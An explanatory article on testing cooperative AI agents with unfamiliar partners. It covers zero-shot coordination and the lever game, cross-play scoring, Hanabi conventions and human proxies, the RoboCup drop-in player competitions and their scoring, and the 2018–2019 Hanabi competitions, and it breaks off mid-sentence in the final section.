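# Ad hoc human-AI coordination challenges: testing agents with partners they have never met

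## How playing with an unfamiliar partner is defined and measured

Ad hoc human-AI coordination is the problem of building an AI agent that can work with a person it has never met, on a task where the two share a goal but have had no chance to agree on a plan. Researchers study it mostly through cooperative games, because a game gives every team a score. In a public challenge, entrants submit agents, and the organisers pair each agent with partners it did not train with and rank it by the joint score. Many of the tests use robot soccer, the card game Hanabi or the cooking game Overcooked.

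Sessions with human partners are expensive and hard to reproduce, so many tests use artificial partners, some of them built from records of human play. It is quite unclear whether an agent's score with artificial partners predicts how it will do with real people.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difficulty with a small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without talking to the other. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payout, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9.

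The usual way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which the agent practises with a copy of itself. The two copies will settle on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1.0. Which one they settle on depends on chance during training, since all nine give the same reward. The pair then scores a perfect 1.0 every time. If one of these agents is paired with an agent from a second, independent run, there is a one in nine chance that both have settled on the same lever, so the expected reward is 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11.

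Only one lever gives a reward of 0.9, and the other nine are identical. Two players who both see that they have no way to agree on one of the nine, and who both look for a lever that stands out, will choose the 0.9 lever and collect 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues based a training method, Other-Play, on this reasoning. They point out that agents trained by self-play would never pick the 0.9 lever.

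How good the 0.9 lever is depends on the partner. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that must play with partners produced by self-play. Those partners never pull the 0.9 lever, so the agent does best to pull one of the 1.0 levers, for an expected reward of about 0.11. Suppose instead that the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pulls one of the other nine at random. The expected reward is then 0.9p for the 0.9 lever and (1 − p)/9 for any 1.0 lever. The two are equal when p is about 0.11, so the 0.9 lever is better if there is more than about an 11% chance that the partner reasons the same way.

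### Self-play and cross-play scores

Write J(x, y) for the average score when x plays in the first seat and y in the second. A training run produces a player for each seat: run A gives A₁ and A₂, and run B gives B₁ and B₂. Then:

Self-play score of A = J(A₁, A₂)

Cross-play score of A and B = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses this cross-play formula. It averages over both ways of assigning the two agents to roles, because the roles may differ. With more than two runs, the evaluator fills in a square grid that pairs every agent with itself and with every other agent. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the average of the other entries is the cross-play score. In the lever game, agents trained through self-play have a self-play score of 1.0 and an expected cross-play score of 0.11.

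The gap can be just as wide in a real game. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with SAD, then a leading self-play method, varying only the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another.

Signals cause the same problem as levers. In a toy game that Hayler and colleagues tested, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. They would earn the full 10 if both used the rule "light on means cat", or if both used "light on means dog". But two strangers who each pick one of these rules at random and follow it will average zero, while removing the wall guarantees 5. In one recorded game,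 the language model Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, treated the first rule as the usual one, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated the second as usual. Both models belong to an earlier generation. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, by Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), newer models that wrote and revised their strategies as code coordinated well in harder games.

Cross-play between runs of one algorithm takes almost no effort to measure, and Chirra and colleagues note that it is still the main measure in the literature. They call a high score necessary but not sufficient. An algorithm whose own runs cannot cooperate is unlikely to do better with outsiders, but runs that cooperate with one another may still share habits that outsiders lack.

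### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research traditions study unfamiliar partners, and they make different assumptions about where the partner comes from.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader of the two. It means cooperating with teammates one has not trained or agreed a plan with, whatever method produced them. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, posed it as a challenge to the field, and their model was pick-up soccer, where a good player can join strangers in a foreign country and work out within minutes whether to play in the centre or in support. They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents:

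1. Draw a task, and draw a team from a pool of possible teammates, keeping only teams that can do the task to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member at random.
3. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second candidate.
4. Repeat many times. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool.

The agent that scores best may change with the pool of partners used in the test. The modern form of the measure is simpler than earlier versions. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, averages an agent's score over a set of held-out partners, which the agent never met in training. In a competition, entrants should also be unable to inspect these partners or train with them.

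Tests also differ in how much the agent may learn about its partner before they play together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) recommended showing the agent ten games that the partner had played with copies of itself. The evaluator would then have the agent play one game with that partner, wipe the agent's memory, and repeat this at least 1,000 times for each partner.

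Zero-shot coordination is the narrower problem of cooperating at first meeting with partners trained separately and, in the strict sense, by the same algorithm. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who can agree in advance on a general learning method but on nothing specific to the game. They cannot agree on names for the levers, which rules out conventions like "always pull the leftmost." The 0.9 lever is the right answer here because the partner is known to reason the same way.

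Playing with a human partner fits the definition of ad hoc teamwork better than that of zero-shot coordination. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which the pool of teammates consists of human strategies. No algorithm trained these people, and they bring shared knowledge that the strict zero-shot setting leaves out. For example, two friends who have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place can draw on what they both know about the city. Chirra and colleagues observe that the standard zero-shot formulation also overlooks groups who agree on conventions before they start, as many Hanabi players do, and as soccer players do when they decide who goes in goal.

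Researchers use zero-shot methods in the hope that agents without arbitrary habits will also work well with people. Cross-play among agents cannot confirm this because it includes no human partners.

### Hanabi and its conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard and colleagues proposed it as an AI benchmark because the players can communicate so little. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own.

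On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This wins back a token.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card for its stack, it stays there. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

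Completing a stack also wins back a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

Under Hanabi's published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Much research has instead let the team keep its points, which *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) calls "lenient" scoring. Hu and colleagues used lenient scoring in their games with human players, while Dizdarević and colleagues score such games as zero. A team that has successfully played 18 cards when it loses its last life gets 18 points under lenient scoring and zero under the published rules. Unfamiliar partners often lose lives, so averages from different studies are comparable only if the studies score these games the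 same way.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore give hints that convey more than their literal meaning. A convention is a shared rule for interpreting that extra meaning.

Suppose the red stack shows a 1 and you can see no other red cards. You hold five cards and know nothing about them. Your partner says "red" and points to your second and fourth cards from the left. If you take the hint literally, you learn that those two cards are red and the other three are not. Nine red cards are unaccounted for, and only the two 2s can be played now, so playing your second card would be reckless, with a 2 in 9 chance of success.

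The H-Group, a circle of players that started in 2016 and meets on hanab.live, would read the hint differently. Its members agree before the game to follow the H-Group conventions, a large collection that they document. According to the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint that leaves out your oldest unhinted card is about the left-most newly hinted card, and it normally means that this card can be played at once. So your second card is the red 2, and you play it. The fourth card should be useful later, which rules out another red 1. If the hint had also covered your fifth and oldest card, it would have been about that card instead, and might have been a warning not to discard it.

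None of this works with a partner who follows different rules. Hu and colleagues found a pair of SAD agents in which one named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took that hint to mean "play your second card".

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how far people's play departs from a literal reading of hints. For every card played in 425 two-player games on hanab.live, it computed the chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared that with the actual result. The players failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal content predicted. On the same turns, the card that looked safest on a literal reading would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card people played failed 5.3% of the time. When simple rule-based agents played with one another, the gap between predicted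 and actual failure rates was −0.6 points, largely because most of their plays were already certain to succeed. The website's regulars probably use conventions more than casual players do. Even so, an agent tuned to partners who mean only what they literally say would miss much of what these players tell it.

### Artificial partners that stand in for people

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to imitate a player. The model learns from recorded games to predict the action the person took in each situation. Dizdarević and colleagues treat this as a classification problem, in which the model takes everything the player has seen and done so far as input and outputs one of the legal moves. Such a model does well in situations like those in the records and poorly in unfamiliar ones.

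A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given fixed partner or set of partners. In the lever game, the best response to someone who always pulls lever 4 is to pull lever 4. Because a low score may reflect a weak partner rather than a bad agent, *JaxAHT* divides an agent's score with each partner by the score of the best response to that partner. An agent that earns 10 points where 12 were possible gets 0.83, and one that earns 15 where 24 were possible gets 0.63. In large games the best response has to be estimated, and *JaxAHT* found that the common way of training one often produces a policy that scores below the true best response, which makes the agent's divided score too high.

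A human proxy is an artificial partner built from records of human play to stand in for a person in tests. The simplest kind is a behavioural cloning model with no further training. The proxies in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) start as behavioural cloning models and are then trained further. A proxy can play thousands of games, and its habits are the same for every entrant. However, an agent trained as a best response to a proxy adapts to that model, and where the model differs from people, the agent can score points that it would not score with a person.

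### Comparing two rankings

To find out whether proxies predict people, a researcher can score the same agents with both and compare the rankings. The usual statistic for this is Kendall's tau. Take four agents with invented scores:

| Agent | Average with proxies | Average with people |
|---|---|---|
| P | 21 | 15 |
| Q | 18 | 16 |
| R | 14 | 11 |
| S | 9 | 8 |

Four agents make six pairs. For each pair, check whether both columns put the same agent ahead. They do for five pairs and disagree about P and Q. With no ties, tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

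tau = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, uses this formula to compare how real and simulated users rank four models. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses tau to check whether a simulated user's ranking of agents matches a reference ranking.

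Tau depends only on the order of the agents. P scores six points lower with people than with proxies, and S scores one point lower, but these drops affect tau only through the swap of P and Q. If every agent scored ten points lower with people, tau could still be 1. For this reason, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* combines the ranking with a measure of whether the gaps between agents agree.

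Two tests that rank only a few agents can also agree by chance. Four agents can finish in 24 orders, and four of those give a tau of at least 0.67 against any fixed ranking, so two unrelated tests would agree at least this well one time in six.

A tau of 1 is not always a realistic target either. *PRISM-X* converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same participant had given directly. The average tau was 0.57.

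## The RoboCup drop-in player competitions

RoboCup is an annual robotics competition in which autonomous robots play soccer. Normally one university or company programs every robot on a team and can decide in advance which one goes to the ball and which defends. In 2013 three RoboCup leagues also held drop-in player challenges, which were pick-up games between teams made up of different entrants' robots. Stone and colleagues had suggested such field tests when they posed the problem of ad hoc teamwork in 2010. No people played, but people judged some of the games.

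*The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes the three events. In the Standard Platform League, every team uses the same 57-centimetre humanoid robot, the Nao, so the teams compete on software. Six teams entered, and their robots played four short games, five a side. In the 2D simulation league, which has simplified players on a flat field, nine teams supplied two players each. The organisers cut each side from eleven players to seven because most teams had built on the same published code, whose eleven-player formations would have given them a shared plan. In the 3D simulation league, which simulates the Nao and its physics, ten teams supplied two players each.

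A simple algorithm chose the sides by repeatedly adding the player with the fewest games so far, breaking ties in favour of players who had met fewer of the others. In the Standard Platform League, organisers announced the sides between 30 minutes and a few hours before each game and told the teams not to plan together.

The robots could send each other short wireless messages in a common format. In 2013 a message gave the robot's position, the ball's position, how long ago the robot had seen the ball and whether it had fallen over. Messages were optional that year, and only one team in the 3D league sent them. The Standard Platform League later added fields for where a robot was heading and which role it wanted, and in 2015 it added fields for suggesting roles to teammates. It made the messages compulsory in 2014 but did not check them. From 2015 a robot could not play if it sent fewer than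 20 messages a minute or left required fields empty. The robots had no way to negotiate. If one announced that it wanted to be goalkeeper, its teammates could ignore it.

### How the scoring worked

The simulation leagues ranked players by average goal difference. A player whose sides win 3–1, lose 0–1 and draw has an average of (2 − 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. Everyone on a side gets the same goal difference for a game, whatever they contributed.

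The Standard Platform League had time for only a few games, so it added marks from human judges. Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, set out how the rules changed. In 2013 three judges gave each robot a teamwork mark from 0 to 10, where 0 meant that it ignored its teammates. They had instructions to disregard individual skill. The final score was:

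Score = average judges' mark + 10 × (average goal difference ÷ best average goal difference of any robot)

B-Human, a German team, had the best goal difference, 1.17, which was converted to a score of 10. Adding the judges' average mark of 6.67 gave it a total of 16.67. Berlin United's goal difference of −1.29 was converted to −11.03, and its average mark of 3.38 brought its total to −7.65. The organisers had meant goals and judges' marks to count equally, but goals largely decided the order because the converted goal differences spanned 21 points and the judges' averages only about 3.

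In 2014 six judges watched each game and scored particular actions, such as 1 to 4 points for a useful pass and −2 for pushing a teammate. *The RoboCup 2014 SPL Drop-in Player Competition*, by Genter, Laue and Stone, reports that in early trials of this scheme, robots that stood and watched for most of the game got better marks than active ones, which sometimes bumped into teammates or took the ball from them. The organisers therefore let judges add or subtract up to 10 points per half for participation.

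They also put both measures on a scale from 0 to 100 before adding them:

Scaled value = 100 × (robot's average − lowest average) ÷ (highest average − lowest average)

This time an absent robot distorted the scoring. Robots lost 20 points for each half they missed, and the Mexican team UTH-CAR, whose robot missed most of its games, averaged −15.6 from the judges. B-Human had the highest average, 4.72. When the scores were rescaled between those two averages, 17 of the 23 robots scored above 70, so the judges' marks again separated the robots less than the organisers wanted.

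For 2015 the organisers replaced goal difference with points for the result (2 for a win, 1 for a draw, 0 for a loss and −2 for not turning up), so that one lopsided game would matter less. They also kept negative averages from stretching the scale and set the maximum score at 200 for the judges' marks and 100 for results. The judges' marks then counted for more than intended, and HULKs, another German team, finished sixth despite having the second-best results.

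### Standings and agreement between the measures

| Standard Platform League | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Games | 4 of 5 minutes | 15 of 20 minutes | 19 of 10 minutes |
| First | B-Human | B-Human | HTWK |
| Second | Nao Devils | HTWK | B-Human |
| Third | rUNSWift | Nao Devils | Nao Devils |
| Correlation of judges' ranking with goals or results | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
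| Correlation of drop-in ranking with main competition | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

These are ordinary correlation coefficients calculated on ranks, so 1 again means identical orders and 0 means no relation, but they are not on the same scale as Kendall's tau. In 2013, for example, the rankings by judges and by goals put 13 of the 15 pairs of teams in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.73, while the coefficient in the table is 0.83.

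Genter and colleagues take the weaker agreement in later years as a sign that judges were measuring something other than goals. But both measures were very noisy, which could also explain it. The judges came from other teams, and some learned they would be judging shortly before the game. In 2014 they rarely wrote down the reasons they were supposed to give. Goal difference credited absent robots with whatever their side did without them, so UTH-CAR tied for 16th of 23 on that measure despite hardly playing.

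The simulation leagues can show how much a short tournament misleads, because the same programs can play again. MacAlpine and colleagues replayed the 2013 2D challenge over 4,200 games, covering every combination of teams. AUTMasterminds, which finished last in the seven games at RoboCup, came third in the replay. Of the 36 pairs among the nine teams, 27 kept their order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.5. The partners and rules were the same both times, but the computers were different. If seven games rank agents this poorly for further games with the same partners, they can hardly be a good guide to how the agents would do with new ones.

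### Ignoring teammates

Starting in 2014, the organisers asked teams after the competition to describe their strategies. Most of the 17 teams that did so that year sent their robot to the ball if it was close or no teammate was going for it, and otherwise moved the robot to a supporting position. Eight said that they did not accept all the information their teammates broadcast. Many robots lost track of where they were on the field and so broadcast wrong positions for themselves and the ball.

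B-Human's robot checked each teammate's reported ball sightings against its own, and relied on a teammate only after several sightings had matched within a certain time. HTWK, from Leipzig, reported in the RoboCup Standard Platform League's *2016 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2016) that it used its normal behaviour and ignored all incoming messages, because this had worked better in tests the year before. HULKs also ignored incoming messages, but took care to send correct ones.

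Whether this helped is less clear than HTWK's tests suggest. In 2015 the top four teams all used information from teammates. NTU RoboPAL from Taiwan, which finished fifth, used none, and its robot simply looked for the ball and kicked it.

The judges' marks also changed how teams played. Some teams avoided playing in goal in 2014 because they thought a goalkeeper had few chances to earn points. B-Human switched passing on for drop-in games, where judges rewarded it, and left it off in normal games. For 2016 it also programmed its robot to point at a teammate when passing and to wave when waiting for a pass, so that judges and spectators could tell a deliberate pass from an accidental one. Such gestures may well raise a robot's teamwork mark without helping its teammates.

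Being wary of teammates also hurt the robots when their teammates were good. In 2014 and 2015, the five best drop-in robots played as a team against the winner of the main competition. They lost 4–2 in 2014, the champion's closest game, and 5–0 in 2015, when several of them kept going for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the robots may have been programmed to expect poor teammates and could not adjust to capable ones. If so, their drop-in scores partly measured how well they suited a weak pool of partners.

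### Separating teamwork from skill

A skilled player improves its side's results even if it cooperates badly. UT Austin Villa, the University of Texas team, won the 3D championship in 2011 and 2012. MacAlpine and colleagues, who belong to the team, replayed the 2013 3D challenge over 630 games. The team's drop-in agent averaged 0.78 goals, while a version that only dribbled and never passed averaged 1.37. They explain that the agent was probably more skilled than most of its teammates, so kicking the ball risked giving it to a worse player.

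The dribbling agent helped its side by keeping the ball from weak teammates, which one could call good teamwork, but it did not assess its teammates and would have treated excellent ones the same way. Average goal difference does not show whether an agent kept the ball because it judged its teammates to be weak or because it would do so with any teammates.

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to subtract skill from the score. Their method has four steps:

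1. For every pair of agents a and b, play a team made up entirely of copies of a against a team of copies of b. Call a's average goal difference relSkill(a, b).
2. Use these figures to predict a's average goal difference in mixed games, assuming that only skill matters. With N agents and K players a side, the prediction is skillAGD(a) = [sum of relSkill(a, b) over all other agents b] ÷ [K × (N − 1)].
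3. Play the mixed games and record a's actual average, dropinAGD(a).
4. Subtract: teamworkAGD(a) = dropinAGD(a) − skillAGD(a).

The formula in step 2 comes from treating the expected score of a mixed game as the average of relSkill over all pairs of opponents. With four agents playing two a side, agent a can partner b, c or d, which makes three possible games. When the three games are added together, the terms that do not involve a cancel, because b's relSkill against c is the negative of c's against b. The sum then contains a's relSkill against each of the other agents twice. Dividing by the four pairs in each game and by the three games leaves one sixth of the sum of a's relSkill against the others, which matches the formula's divisor of K × (N − 1) = 2 × 3 = 6.

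To test the method, MacAlpine and Stone built ten agents for the 3D league, two at each of five skill levels set by capping walking speed. At each level, one agent left the ball to a closer teammate, while a "poor teamwork" version went for it anyway unless that teammate was a copy of itself. The two versions behave identically in a team of copies, so they have the same skillAGD. The fastest agents beat the four slower levels by 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals. Counting each margin twice, because each level has two agents, gives a sum of 8.22. Dividing this by 5 × 9 gives the fastest agents a skillAGD of 0.183.

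They then played 1,260 mixed games. Six of the ten agents show the pattern:

| Walking speed | Teamwork | skillAGD | dropinAGD | teamworkAGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | normal | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.021 |
| 100% | poor | 0.183 | 0.109 | −0.074 |
| 80% | normal | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 80% | poor | 0.000 | −0.101 | −0.101 |
| 60% | normal | −0.174 | −0.055 | 0.119 |
| 60% | poor | −0.174 | −0.196 | −0.022 |

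On goal difference alone, the fastest agent with poor teamwork ranks above the agents with normal teamwork that run at 80% and 60% speed. After the subtraction, all five normal agents are above zero and all five poor ones are below. But the gap between the lowest normal agent (0.013) and the highest poor one (−0.022) is smaller than the standard error of about 0.065 for averages from 630 games in the earlier 3D replays.

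The table also shows a bias toward slow agents, which tend to get higher teamwork scores than fast ones. With a wider range of speeds, the bias was large enough that a slow agent with poor teamwork scored above three faster, normal ones. The prediction in step 2 seems to underestimate weak players, because a whole team of them loses heavily but a single one does less damage among better teammates.

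MacAlpine and Stone corrected for this by adding reference agents with the same teamwork but different skill. They fitted a curve to the references' teamwork scores and shifted every agent's score so that a reference of equal skill would score zero. In the wider test, the two normal agents not used to fit the curve had corrected scores of 0.020 and −0.024, and the three poor ones scored between −0.125 and −0.196. The correction separated the two groups much more clearly, although this result comes from only five agents.

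They applied the corrected measure to ten programs from the 2015 3D challenge. Adding five reference agents made 378,378 games possible, so they played 1,000 and estimated the rest with a regression. Before the correction, the least skilled program, HfutEngine3D, had the highest teamwork score of the ten. After it, UT Austin Villa had the highest, at 0.375. FUT-K ranked second in skill but sixth in corrected teamwork, while magmaOffenburg ranked sixth in skill and third in teamwork. MacAlpine and Stone observed that most of the programs with low scores before the correction got in their teammates' way when going for the ball, while their own team's agent was designed to avoid this.

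Ranking the programs by skill and by corrected teamwork still puts 37 of the 45 pairs in the same order, a Kendall's tau of 0.64. Teams that write good walking and kicking code may also write good teammates, or the correction may not have removed all the effect of skill from the teamwork measure.

Step 1 also has a difficulty, because a team of copies can coordinate in ways that its members could not with strangers. MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge that this may affect the result. Their measure of skill is an agent's performance with copies of itself, much like a self-play score. An agent that relies on private conventions would do very well in step 1 and badly in step 3, so the method would rate it as a skilled player with poor teamwork. That rating fairly describes how it plays with strangers, but it does not show whether the agent is good at soccer on its own.

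### What became of the competition

RoboCup's Standard Platform League made the drop-in competition voluntary in 2016 and replaced it in the 2017 rulebook with a tournament for mixed teams, in which two teams applied as a pair and stayed together throughout. The organisers hoped that pairings could eventually change during the event.

B-Human and HULKs entered together and won all four of their games. *B-Human 2017* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2017) explains that they chose each other partly because their universities are about an hour apart, so they could meet to test. They agreed on five roles, named after chess pieces, for their six robots, and on a protocol for sharing what the robots saw. HULKs had ignored every message in the 2016 drop-in games but now sent and used them. The teams' separately written programs cooperated, but this was no longer ad hoc teamwork because the teams had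 agreed on a plan beforehand.

RoboCup's Humanoid League, in which teams could build their own robots, also held drop-in games in 2017. The University of Hamburg's team describes a scoring system that gave each robot points for being in play when a goal was scored and more for scoring it, but the Standard Platform League had told its judges not to reward goals individually, so that defenders would not be at a disadvantage. The two leagues merged for RoboCup 2026, according to RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026). The Humanoid Soccer League's *Call for Participation* encourages teams to apply jointly.

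## The 2018 and 2019 Hanabi competitions

The RoboCup leagues had time for only a few drop-in games, which made their rankings unreliable. Programs can play thousands of games of Hanabi quickly, and in 2018 the IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games (CIG) held a contest that took advantage of this. *The 2018 Hanabi competition*, by the organisers Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle (2019), describes two tracks.

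In the mirror track, copies of one agent filled every seat, so the track measured self-play. In the mixed track, the agent took one seat and copies of a single partner program took the rest. Every agent played the same 250 shuffles of the deck at each player count from two to five, for a total of 1,000 games in the mirror track. The mixed track repeated these games with each of seven partners, for a total of 7,000.

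Entrants wrote their agents in Java and submitted them through an online system, according to the IEEE CIG call for entries. An agent needed only one function, which received the game as that player saw it, including past hints and moves, and returned a move. Each move had a limit of 40 milliseconds, which the organisers took from contests in real-time video games. An agent that exceeded the limit was out of the game and kept only the score reached so far. The organisers restarted the agents before each game, so nothing an agent had learned about a partner carried over. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points.

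### The partners and the results

Each partner followed a fixed list of rules and made the move given by the first rule that applied. IGGI, for example, plays a card that is certain to fit. If it has no such card, it hints at a useful card in a teammate's hand. If it can't do that either, it discards a card that can no longer score, or otherwise its oldest card. Five of the seven partners came with the competition software. Many of that software's agents come from *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017). The other two partners were new, and the organisers kept the full list of partners secret until after the contest.

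Only two serious agents appear in the results. James Goodman's won both tracks, and NYUGameLab's came second. A third, called thunder, moved at random. In the mirror track they scored 20.57, 17.52 and 1.27. The mixed track went as follows:

| Partner | How it plays | Goodman | NYUGameLab | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved (new) | Rules found by an evolutionary search | 18.71 | 18.06 | 7.68 |
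| Piers | Like IGGI, but takes some risks | 18.09 | 17.57 | 6.89 |
| VDB-paper | Plays cards at least 60% likely to fit | 17.54 | 17.10 | 6.93 |
| IGGI | Plays only cards certain to fit | 17.15 | 17.20 | 7.08 |
| Internal | Plays safe cards, hints only after discarding useless ones | 13.10 | 13.72 | 4.52 |
| Handcrafted (new) | Plays cards as if teammates were using a "finesse" | 4.61 | 3.01 | 1.00 |
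| Flawed | Plays cards only 25% likely to fit, hints at random | 3.48 | 3.31 | 1.71 |
| **Average** | | **13.24** | **12.85** | **5.12** |

Goodman's lead shrank from 3.05 points in the mirror track to 0.39 in the mixed track. Without one partner, Handcrafted, the gap between the two agents falls to 0.19. Handcrafted scored very poorly even with copies of itself. It used finesses, in which a player plays a card nobody has hinted at because a hint to someone else implies that it fits, although its teammates were not signalling them.

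Scores also depended less on the entrant in games with more players. The random agent averaged 1.79 in two-player games and 7.45 in five-player games, where four competent partners could often make up for its poor play. Averaging over all player counts therefore gives a lot of weight to games in which the entrant mattered less.

Not all of the secret partners were new to the entrants. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) describes NYUGameLab's method, a genetic algorithm that searches for the best order of rules. The team used the 2017 agents as partners when evolving its mixed-track entry. Goodman's agent included models of eight of the same agents, among them IGGI, Piers, Flawed and the VDB strategy. Strictly speaking, only Evolved and Handcrafted were held-out partners.

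### How ordinary tree search leaks information

Goodman's agents used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many continuations of the game. It records the average score that follows each move and simulates higher-scoring moves more often. A standard version of the method deals any hidden cards at random at the start of each simulation.

*Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (Goodman, 2019) explains why this fails in Hanabi. Players can see their partner's hand but not their own. Suppose player A sees that player B holds a red 2 that would fit. In every game A simulates, B can play that card for a point, with or without a hint. The search therefore gives hints no value, even though the real B cannot see the card and has no reason to play it without one. In four-player tests with random play after the searched moves, this method averaged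 about 3.9 points, and raising the time per move from 0.1 to 3 seconds made no difference.

Goodman's remedy was to re-determinise, or deal again, during the search. Whenever a simulated game reaches B's turn, the program replaces B's hand with random cards that match the hints B has received. Suppose each of the five stacks shows a 1. If we ignore the cards B can see in A's hand, 45 cards are unaccounted for and ten of them are 2s. A card B knows nothing about is therefore playable in about 22% of the simulated games, and playing it loses a life in the others. Once A has hinted "two", the card is always playable, so the search can measure the hint's value.

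After B's turn, the program restores B's real cards where it can. If the imagined B has played a yellow 5 instead of the red 2, the yellow 5 stays on the discard pile, and the rest of that imagined game continues from a position A knows to be impossible. The result still counts towards A's choice of move. Goodman calls this a significant theoretical weakness, although the method worked well in practice.

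Without other changes, re-determinising raised the average score at 3 seconds a move from 3.9 to only 5.2. Goodman then used simple rules to cut the moves under consideration from as many as 32 to at most nine, and finished the imagined games with a strategy much like VDB-paper's. With these changes, the agent averaged 19.84 with re-determinising and 8.97 without it. Adding a convention that a hint to the next player about a single card means "play this now" raised the average to 20.81.

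All of these searches took far longer than 40 milliseconds. For the contest, Goodman trained a small neural network to estimate the final score, using positions from slow searches, so the agent could evaluate a position without simulating the rest of the game.

### Identifying an unknown partner

Goodman's mixed-track agent searched over its own moves without re-determinising, and predicted its partners' moves from ten possible strategies: the eight published ones and two of his own. Before each simulated game, it drew a strategy for each partner according to how probable that strategy currently seemed.

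The probabilities changed after every real move by a partner. A neural network looked at the move and the situation and estimated how likely it was that each of the ten strategies had produced it. The agent then applied Bayes' rule:

New weight of a strategy = old weight × the network's estimate for that strategy

It rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Nine strategies each started at e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and Goodman's own strategy with the "play this now" convention started with the rest, almost 1.

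Suppose the partner is Flawed, and after each of its moves the network gives 0.5 for Flawed and 0.005 for Goodman's strategy. These estimates are invented. Each move then multiplies the odds in favour of Flawed by 100. Leaving out the other eight strategies:

| Moves seen | Odds of Flawed against Goodman's strategy | Probability of Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | almost 0 |
| 1 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | almost 0 |
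| 8 | 0.042 | 4% |
| 9 | 4.2 | 81% |

The agent would treat Flawed as a competent player for eight moves and then reverse that judgment almost at once. If each move favoured Flawed by only 10 to 1, the switch would take 18 moves, but nobody gets more than 15 turns in a five-player game, so the agent would never identify its partner there. Goodman also capped each update at a factor of a million to limit the harm from one bad estimate, so a switch needs at least three moves.

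Goodman calls the uneven starting weights "rather arbitrary", but they gave better results than equal weights even when the partners were a uniform mix of the ten strategies. Assuming that a partner plays well seems to have helped more than identifying it quickly. The organisers saw no sign that modelling the partner had given the winner an advantage over NYUGameLab's fixed rules, but the contest was a poor test of this because the two agents differed in many other ways. *Evaluating the Effects on Monte Carlo Tree Search of Predicting Co-operative Agent Behaviour* (Walton-Rivers, 2022) made a closer comparison and found that tree search in Hanabi scored higher when it predicted its partners' moves.

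### The learning track

The contest returned in 2019 at the IEEE Conference on Games (CoG) in London, with one second per move and a third track, the learning track. In this track, each partner had a label, such as A or B, that stayed the same from game to game. The organisers no longer restarted the entrant's agent between games, so it could gather statistics on each label and adjust. Two labels could stand for the same strategy. An agent's score was its average over all games, including the early ones in which it was still learning.

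The organisers do not seem to have published any results from 2019. Hanabi contests continue elsewhere, and as of 2026 Softmax's *Hanabi* is an ongoing league for agents controlled by language models.

The best evidence on the learning track's format comes from an experiment by members of the NYUGameLab team. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, described each partner by two numbers that an agent can work out from what it sees during play:

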